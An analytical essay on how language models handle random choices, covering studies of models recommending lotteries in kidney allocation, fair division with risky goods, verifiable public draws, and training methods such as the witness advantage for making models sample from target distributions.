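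Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Suppose 30% of people would flip a coin over a certain pair of patients, and a model does so 30% of the time. 70% of the model's coin flips will still be paired with the answer of someone who chose a patient. Comparing answers one by one therefore can't distinguish a model with the wrong frequencies from one with the right frequencies whose individual answers happen to differ from people's.

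Such comparisons can even favour the worse model. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether their share of a pirates' treasure was acceptable, then fine-tuned two models on the human answers. The models improved mainly by giving the most common human answer. Suppose three people in four accept a share. A model that always accepts it agrees with a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, while one that accepts it 75% of the time agrees only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Han and colleagues' use of greedy decoding for the open models may also have contributed, because even a model that had learned the 75:25 split would then always accept.

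### Models that refuse to choose

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found almost the opposite behaviour in newer models. In their main allocation scenario, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. A doctor expects both to recover equally well and live equally long. The options are Patient A, Patient B and "Decide Randomly".

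The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. Together these chose the random draw in 82.6% of trials. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and the remaining 29% or so preferred the draw.

The models assigned Patient B some blame. In a closely related scenario, they rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, compared with a human average of 4.42. But their average agreement that it would be unfair to decide based on the behaviour was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

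Hosseini and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of five configurations. In 279 answers, the model rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose the draw. In 97% of these, the reasoning mentioned that responsibility and gave fairness as a reason to set it aside. This shows that the position is coherent. However, the written reasons may not be what produced the answers, and the researchers classified them with a fairly crude keyword search.

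Not all models prefer a draw. Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose Patient A and never chose the draw. GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B about a fifth of the time, far more often than people did.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

When Hosseini and colleagues renamed the third option from "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" for some of the models, its share fell only from 79.3% to 73.5%, so the name doesn't explain why the models chose it so often.

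Their explanation is that the earlier scenarios gave models legitimate grounds for a choice, such as age, whereas their own scenarios left only past conduct. This can't be quite right, because three of the 14 pairs of patients in the earlier study differed only in drinking, and the models still seldom flipped a coin. In one pair, both patients were 32 and had no children, but one had two drinks a day and the other had none.

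But those descriptions didn't say whether drinking would affect the transplant, so a model could prefer the lighter drinker because a heavier drinker might do worse afterwards. Hosseini and colleagues ruled this out by stating that both patients had the same prospects. The important difference may therefore be that statement about prognosis rather than the absence of other differences between the patients.

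The earlier study also told models at the outset to choose which of two patients should receive the kidney. This instruction may have discouraged them from flipping a coin. Most of its models were older, and only Llama 3.3 70B appeared in both studies.

Earlier questions in the same conversation also affected the models' choices. In the newer study, asking each question in a fresh conversation reduced random choices from 83% to 64%. In the earlier study, it slightly increased them. Without the conversation history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same models both sets of scenarios, with and without the sentence about prognosis.

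### A fixed answer that recommends a lottery

GPT-5.5 answered "decide randomly" in all 90 trials of the reasoning experiment. It recommended a lottery each time but didn't hold one itself, so its answers varied no more than those of a policy that always names Patient A. The table compares this policy with some others, assuming that someone tosses a fair coin whenever the answer is to decide randomly.

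| Who decides | "Patient A" | "Patient B" | "Decide randomly" | Patient B's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person picked at random from the human study | 67.6% | 3.2% | 29.2% | 17.8% |
| A model that always names Patient A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A model that always recommends a draw | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| A model that names each patient half the time | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The last two policies give Patient B the same chance, but only the one that recommends a draw can be the sole optimum of a sample-level reward. The newer models' preference for a draw is therefore not evidence that their developers have trained them to randomise.

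The overall figure of 82.6% can mislead in a similar way. Most configurations recommended a draw almost every time and a few seldom or never did, so the figure doesn't describe a typical model. Patient B's chance therefore depends heavily on which model the hospital uses.

Hosseini and colleagues don't say whether the people or the models are right, since there is no consensus on whether conduct should affect treatment. They also offered no option between giving Patient B no chance and a 50% chance, so someone who thinks that smoking slightly weakens B's claim might want to give B 40% but couldn't. The 17.8% in the table comes from disagreement between people, although it resembles a weighted lottery, and few of them may think that Patient B deserves a 17.8% chance.

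### Equal chances can still produce unfair results

A lottery settles who gets a single kidney, but when there are several goods, equal chances don't guarantee a fair result. In the earlier coin toss for two equal items, both people had the same chance, but one person got both items.

The goods themselves can also be risky. The two allocations in *Fair Division of Lotteries* with opposite chances of avoiding envy come from an example with two fishers, Tina, who wants only tuna, and Sam, who wants only salmon. They have to divide three fishing grounds, two of which each yield 5 tons of both fish. The third is unexplored and has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons of tuna and, independently, a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons of salmon.

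Suppose Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one. Each can expect 10 tons, so neither envies the other beforehand. Afterwards, both are free of envy only if Sam's ground has salmon and no tuna, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Now suppose each takes one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one. Tina envies Sam beforehand, because she expects 5 tons of tuna from her share and would expect 15 from his. But with a probability of 0.99 the unexplored ground has no tuna, and she does not envy him afterwards.

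The conflict is so sharp because the unexplored ground nearly always yields nothing and very occasionally yields an enormous catch. The conflict disappears if catches follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and each ground has the same average yield of both fish. Any division that is envy-free in expectation then also has the best available chance of being envy-free afterwards.

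When there is a series of goods to allocate, it also matters whether the draws are separate or coordinated. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the same parking space for each of ten weeks. If they toss a coin every week, there is an 11% chance that one of them gets the space at least eight times. If they toss once and then alternate, each still has an even chance of getting it in any given week, and each is certain to get it five times. *Randomized Online Fair Division* develops a more general rule for goods that arrive one at a time, which gives everyone an equal chance of each good but coordinates the draws. In large groups, this rule protects the worst-off person much better than separate draws do.

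Drawing lots for every item is one way to treat people fairly over time, but it can also leave everyone worse off than a rule that considers their preferences. *On the fair division of a random object* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019) gives an example in which two repairers share jobs from three towns, and each prefers to work close to home. If a manager tosses a coin for every job, each repairer has an expected cost of 2. A rule that takes account of how much each repairer minds each job reduces these costs to about 1.40 and 1.88.

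### Who should hold the coin?

If a model names the winner itself, it has to draw at random, which language models do badly. Its draws are also hard to check. An auditor could send the same prompt 1,000 times and estimate the model's probabilities to within about three percentage points. But this wouldn't show whether the official had repeated the prompt until it produced the name they wanted, and a new version of the model could have different probabilities. Han and colleagues contrast language models with older decision systems, which followed explicit rules that people could audit.

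A public draw avoids most of these problems. For the patients with survival chances of 51% and 49%, the hospital could assign the numbers 00 to 50 to the first and 51 to 99 to the second, and record this before the draw. It could then use the next two digits from a public source of random numbers that it doesn't control. Anyone with the record could confirm the result, and nobody could secretly draw again. Using codes instead of names would protect the patients' privacy, and a source that published new digits every minute would avoid delaying an urgent operation.

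This also answers much of the worry that nobody can contest a lottery. A loser can't argue that the digits should have been different, but she can check that the hospital used the right ones, and she can challenge who was on the list and how the hospital set the weights. If a model estimated the survival chances, most disputes will be about those estimates, and a fair draw doesn't correct errors in them.

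A model can still recommend the draw, but "decide randomly" is too vague, because if nobody arranges a draw, the official may simply pick someone. A better answer would say who should take part, with what chances and why, and which source of random numbers to use. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that the system log when a model declines to choose, so that others can review it, and that audits monitor how a model's behaviour shifts after updates and changes in prompting.

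For small matters, such as who speaks first at a meeting, a public draw isn't worth arranging, and people will just ask the model for a name. In those cases, the developer needs the policy itself to produce the right probabilities.

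## How can training score a distribution when it sees only samples?

Language models are bad at making random choices, even simple ones like coin flips. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of its answers were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, 52% of its answers were 37. It answered "heads" in 85% of coin flips.

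GPT-4o can fail to sample from a distribution that it can describe correctly. When Jang and colleagues told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls, and when they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 70% and 30%. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, can't fix this. On some targets, the most likely answer was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. Turning those odds into 70:30 would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

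Newer models have the same problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the 11 models failed the statistical test on all 15. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 draws in one response. The best model then passed on 40% of the distributions, and the median pass rate was 7%. A model writing many coin flips in one response can see its earlier flips and make up for a shortage of tails, but it can't do this when someone asks for only one flip.

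Post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, makes sampling worse. Jang and colleagues measured the error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target probabilities. For a coin, this is the error in the probability of heads. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a model from every stage, the average distance was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

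Reinforcement learning therefore added the smallest of the three increases, so rewards on single outputs can't be the whole explanation. Extra training alone isn't enough to cause the problem either. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra training tokens but no instruction tuning scored 0.17, slightly better than its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. But base models also sample unreliably. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their tuned versions failed on both targets with five unequal options, so undoing post-training wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

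### Scoring several outputs together

A scorer that reads one output can't detect any of this, but one that reads two outputs can notice when they are the same. Let f be a fixed score for k outputs that the policy draws independently for the same prompt. Its average is

Σ π(y₁) π(y₂) … π(yₖ) f(y₁, y₂, …, yₖ)

where the sum runs over every possible list of k outputs. Each term multiplies k of the policy's probabilities, so the average is a polynomial of degree k in those probabilities. With k = 1 it is the ordinary expected reward, which is linear. With k = 2 it is quadratic, so it can be highest in the middle. The converse also holds. Every polynomial of degree k or less is the average of some score on k outputs, because a term of lower degree can ignore the extra outputs.

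Scoring pairs is therefore enough for the welfare function W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂, which ranked Diamond's coin above either certain result. Let u₁(y) be 1 if output y names Ann and 0 otherwise, and let u₂(y) do the same for Bob. The pair score is

f(y, y′) = u₁(y) + u₂(y) + u₁(y)u₂(y′)

The last term needs two outputs because a single output never names both people, so u₁(y)u₂(y) is always zero. But y and y′ are independent, so the average of u₁(y)u₂(y′) is Ann's chance times Bob's chance.

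| First output, second output | Pair score | Probability under a fair coin | Probability under "always Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ann | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Ann, Bob | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bob, Ann | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bob, Bob | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average score | | 1.25 | 1 |

The order of the two outputs doesn't matter, so we can give both mixed pairs the average of their scores, 1.5. A pair then scores 1 if the names match and 1.5 if they differ. A developer can write this rule without knowing the policy's probabilities, because the second output stands in for them.

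Scoring pairs can also reward a required mixture. If a library wants half its recommendations to be local, it can score a pair ¼ when one book is local and the other foreign, and −¼ when both are of the same kind. If each book is local with probability p, the average score is −(p − ½)², which is highest at p = ½ and falls as p moves away from it.

A quota of "at least half" is harder because the score must jump at the threshold, and no polynomial can jump. Larger sets approximate the jump more closely. Suppose the library scores a set 1 if most of its books are local and 0 otherwise. A policy that recommends local books 40% of the time scores 1 on about 25% of sets of 11 books, but on only 2% of sets of 101.

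Scoring sets doesn't always favour variety. If a set's score is the average reward of its members, its expected value is the ordinary expected reward. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) therefore reserves the term *set reinforcement learning* for goals that no fixed score on single outputs can reproduce. Even for some of these goals, a policy that always gives the same output can be optimal. If a set scores 1 when at least one of its k answers is correct and 0 otherwise, the average score is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability of a correct answer. This rises with p, so always giving the same correct answer is optimal.

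### Why one score for the whole group cancels out

Developers who want to score sets can use the outputs that training already produces. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each a reward. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.

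Arabi and colleagues prove that when all the outputs in a group share one reward, every advantage is zero, because an output's advantage is measured against the group's average. Suppose we train a model to simulate a fair coin and score each group by how far its frequencies are from 50:50. A group of three heads and one tail is off by 0.25, so each output gets a reward of −0.25. The group's average is also −0.25, which makes every advantage zero. When they tried a shared reward for ten training steps, the model received no updates.

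One fix is to sample several groups for the same prompt and compare their scores. This restores the training signal, but the signal is crude because every output in a group shares the same score. If a group of three heads and one tail scores worse than a group with two of each, training makes all four outputs in the first group less likely, including the tail, even though the group had too few tails. These mistakes average out only over many groups.

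The repaired score also has a bias, because a small group's frequencies differ from the target even when the policy is perfect. Suppose a policy should answer "heads" with probability 0.005 and each group has 64 answers. A policy that always answers "tails" is 0.005 away from the target in every group. A perfect policy produces no heads in about 73% of groups and at least one in the rest, where the frequency of heads is therefore at least three times the target. Its average distance is about 0.0073, so the policy that never answers "heads" scores better.

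### A separate signal for each output

Arabi and colleagues avoid both problems by starting from the squared distance between the policy and the target q:

D(π) = Σ [π(x) − q(x)]²

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, such as "heads" and "tails". D is quadratic, so comparing pairs of outputs is enough to estimate it without the bias. Training should lower D, and the rate at which −D rises with π(x) is 2[q(x) − π(x)]. This is the kind of policy-dependent reward that general-utility reinforcement learning uses. The training software may not know π(x), but it can estimate it from how often the other outputs in the group gave the same outcome. So an output with outcome x receives

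A = 2 [q(x) − frequency of x among the other outputs]

Arabi and colleagues call this the *witness advantage*, after a function that statisticians use to show where two distributions differ. Take the group of three heads and one tail, with a fair target:

- For each head, the other three outputs are two heads and a tail. The frequency of heads among them is 2/3, so A = 2(1/2 − 2/3) = −1/3.
- For the tail, the other three outputs are all heads. The frequency of tails among them is 0, so A = 2(1/2 − 0) = 1.

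These advantages add up to zero, so subtracting the group's average doesn't change them. Training makes the tail more likely and the heads less likely. In a group of two heads and two tails, each output gets 1/3, and subtracting the average leaves zero, as it should for a group that matches the target.

The formula leaves out the output being scored because every output matches itself. If the software counted it, a lone tail in a group of four would have an estimated frequency of 1/4, however rarely the policy produced tails. Rare outcomes would look more common than they are, and training would push the policy to produce fewer of them.

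Before GRPO subtracts the group's average, the expected update follows the gradient of −D exactly for any group of two or more. Subtracting the average adds a slight push towards concentration, and with groups of two the method fails. Suppose the target is 60% heads, and a group contains one head and one tail. The witness advantage is 1.2 for the head and 0.8 for the tail, and subtraction turns these into 0.2 and −0.2. Every mixed pair therefore pushes the policy towards heads, while matching pairs have no effect. This makes the goal linear again, and the best policy is "always heads". With larger groups the shift is small, at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation distance for a group of size G, or 0.016 for a group of 64.

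### How well does it work?

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 80 target distributions. Training used groups of 64 and took about an hour on one graphics processor. For the coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which removed most of the error but was still about eight times the target.

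To compare targets fairly, the table shows the median distance after subtracting what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The first two rows exclude the Zipf targets, which have a few common outcomes and a long tail of rare ones.

| Targets | Untrained model | Witness advantage | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.477 | 0.101 | 0.053 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.094 |
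| Five new families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The training also improved results on four of the five new families, such as the highest of several dice. Using the right answer to pick the best temperature for each target removed only 19% of the error on these families. Larger untrained models did no better than the small one.

In a separate run, the researchers trained the model on coloured balls drawn from an urn and on answers to opinion questions. This removed at least 80% of the error on new prompts of both kinds. It removed 56% to 69% of the error when the prompt didn't state the probabilities and the model had to infer them from context. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 2.1 points.

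Two simpler rewards show which parts of the method matter. Giving each group one score and comparing across groups left the median error on the non-Zipf training targets unchanged. Giving each output only the sign of its witness advantage worked about as well as the full version on most families but failed on Zipf targets, where the median distance ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full version. An outcome with a target probability of 0.001 has a frequency among the other 63 outputs of either zero, which is too low, or at least 1/63, which is far too high. The sign therefore depends only on whether the outcome appeared, and this reward keeps raising the outcome's probability until it reaches about 0.011.

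The evidence for giving each output its own signal is weaker on the new families. The shared group score also reduced the error there, by 25% to 31% depending on the group size, compared with 34% to 39% for the witness advantage, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Some of the transfer may come from something simpler than learning to match probabilities.

An entropy bonus, which encourages randomness whatever the target, made sampling worse than no training at all, raising the error on the training targets to 0.663. This is unsurprising, since a coin that should almost always land tails needs less randomness.

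### Do we need reinforcement learning for this?

If a developer can write down the target distribution, ordinary supervised training can use it directly. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, compare two ways. The first calculates the right probability for every token and trains the model's probabilities towards those values. Suppose the valid outputs are 12, 15 and 27, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6. The second method draws outputs from the target with an ordinary random number generator and trains the model to imitate them. It needs about ten times as many updates because each draw carries less information.

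Both work because the loss isn't linear in the policy's probabilities. The loss is the average of −log π(x) over draws from the target. For a fair coin, it is 0.69 if the policy is fair and 1.20 if the policy answers "heads" 90% of the time, and the fair policy is the only optimum.

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions. On 12 other families, sampling error fell by a median factor of two to four. Eight of the 12 models also gave more distinct answers to requests such as naming a random city, for which no one had listed the valid answers. But greater variety wasn't always useful. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers on a test of open-ended requests, but its score for useful variety fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with the first method. Many models also got worse at arithmetic, perhaps because they had trained on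 short answers without reasoning.

In the comparison by Arabi and colleagues, supervised training fitted familiar families better than the witness advantage did. But it also lowered the model's scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on a test of following instructions, while the witness advantage left both almost unchanged. I wouldn't conclude that supervised training must lower these scores, because the supervised run had no KL penalty and a learning rate five times as high, and the researchers hadn't tuned it to preserve other abilities.

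Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the developer can't write the outputs in advance. The witness advantage requires a target probability for an outcome and a program that recognises that outcome in whatever the model wrote. Baldelli and colleagues point out that if the outputs and their probabilities are easy to list, a random number generator is exact and takes less compute than any training.

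### Rewarding variety without a target

Often a developer wants a range of good answers but has no particular proportions in mind. Hamid and colleagues' *polychromic objective* scores a set of answers by multiplying its average reward by its diversity. A set of good answers that are all alike therefore scores badly, as does a set of varied failures.

They tested the new objective on small agents that move through grids of rooms, counting two routes as different if they visited different rooms. When the task was to reach a named object, agents trained with the new objective succeeded 80% of the time, against 73% and 46% for two standard algorithms. The gain was larger when the starting point was moved to another room, where the success rates were 61%, 41% and 21%. In another task, finding triangles in a network, the new objective produced slightly fewer valid answers than one of the standard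 algorithms but a larger number of distinct ones.

*Poly-EPO* adapts the objective to language models. Another model reads the sampled outputs and sorts them into clusters by reasoning strategy. A set's diversity is the number of clusters represented in it divided by its size. The method forms overlapping sets from one group of outputs, so eight outputs give 70 sets of four. An output's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

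This construction also solves the cancellation problem for the fair coin. In the group of three heads and one tail, if a pair scores 1 when it matches and 1.5 when it differs, the six pairs average 1.25. The pairs that contain the tail average 1.5, so the tail's advantage is 0.25. The pairs that contain a given head average 1.17, so that head's advantage is −0.083. These advantages are a quarter of the witness advantages, so for a fair coin the welfare function and the squared distance give the same training signal, apart from its size.

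On mathematics problems, *Poly-EPO* reports gains of up to 20% in the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. Models trained with GRPO fell behind the base model once each had 32 attempts, because their attempts were too alike. The number of successful strategies also rose during Poly-EPO training, but this is weaker evidence because the model that counted the strategies also made the judgements used to set rewards in training.

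The objective can reward a wrong answer for being unusual. Suppose three outputs solve a problem correctly by the same method, and a fourth tries another method and gets it wrong. Of the four possible sets of three outputs, the one with only correct answers has an average reward of 1 and a diversity of 1/3, so it scores 0.33. Each of the other three sets has an average reward of 2/3 and a diversity of 2/3, so it scores 0.44. The wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.028, and each correct answer gets −0.009. Under ordinary GRPO, the wrong answer would get −0.75.

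*Poly-EPO* argues for this because a new method may fail several times before it works. That is a good reason when the model is practising on problems whose answers a program can check, but a poor one when the trained policy will answer users directly, since an unfamiliar style does not make a wrong answer correct.

### Putting the distribution inside one output

The model can also list several answers with probabilities in a single output. The scorer can then read the distribution, so an ordinary reward is enough, as it was when the model recommended that an official draw lots.

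*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains a model to list several answers with a probability for each, in medical diagnosis, questions with missing information and programming. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The average penalty is lowest when the model states each answer's actual chance of being correct. If a diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.4 and 0.6 for stating 1.

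Without the Brier score, the reward only counts correct answers. A model trained that way to give three diagnoses at a time produced about eight different diagnoses in 30, compared with about four for a model trained to give one at a time. A list took 56% as many tokens as three separate answers. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the other model's single answer. In programming, the first answer's accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

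On the questions with missing information, the stated probabilities were too high. They tended to add up to 1, even though the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time.

The Brier score only works where there is a fact to check, and there is none when a model is supposed to pick "Ann" 50% of the time. For a fair draw, the scorer would have to compare the model's listed probabilities with a target, and another program would have to make the draw. Large models may need little training to list the probabilities accurately. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's descriptions were within 0.05 of the target on every task. For opinion surveys, asking GPT-4o once to describe the public's answers gave an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for adding up its answers in the roles of 100 different people. Smaller models can't be relied on for this. The probabilities listed by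 Arabi and colleagues' untrained model were about as inaccurate as its draws.

### What the developer still has to supply

The witness advantage needs a target, which sampling cannot provide. If the developer trains on many stated targets, users can set their own in the prompt, for example by writing "Ann with probability 60%". But when a user only asks "Ann or Bob?", the developer must decide what target the question implies. Methods without an explicit target also involve such a choice. MARA and inverse probability scaling treat equally rewarded outputs or outcomes equally, and *Poly-EPO* relies on another model's classification of which strategies differ. If that model put two of Bob's arguments in separate clusters and all of Ann's in one, the training would favour Bob.

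Rare outcomes need large groups. For the coin with a target of 0.005, a group of 64 is too small in theory as well as in practice. If we ignore the KL penalty, the formula that Arabi and colleagues derive gives zero as the best probability of heads once GRPO has subtracted the group's average. The best probability is positive only for groups of at least 102. An error of 0.005 is small by most measures, but if heads means that an applicant gets a place, it removes the applicant's entire 1-in-200 chance. Omitting the subtraction would remove this bias but probably make updates noisier.

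Training also needs some initial variety. If all 64 outputs in a group are the same, they get the same witness advantage, and subtracting the average leaves zero. When a model favors one answer by a million to one, the other appears in only about one group in 16,000. The coin that Arabi and colleagues repaired started at 0.678, a much easier case. For a model that has collapsed completely, a developer could first use supervised training to supply the missing answer, then switch to reinforcement learning.

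The witness advantage can also reward a bad output for being rare. Suppose a group contains three heads and one piece of nonsense, which has a target of zero. Each head gets −1/3 and the nonsense gets 0. Subtracting the average, −1/4, gives the nonsense an advantage of +1/4, so training makes it more likely. This corrects itself as nonsense becomes more common or heads become less common, and fewer than 1% of the trained model's answers were unusable. A separate penalty for unusable answers would still be sensible.

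The witness advantage measures frequency and ignores quality, so a developer who cares about both has to combine it with an ordinary reward. Doing so can also reduce the effect of errors in that reward. In the earlier coin example, where the fitted rewards were mistakenly 1 for "heads" and 0.9 for "tails", subtracting D from the average reward moves the best probability of heads from 100% to ½ + 0.1/4, or 52.5%. The error now shifts the probability only 2.5 percentage points from even. Giving D more weight would reduce this shift further, but would also make the policy less responsive to real differences in quality.
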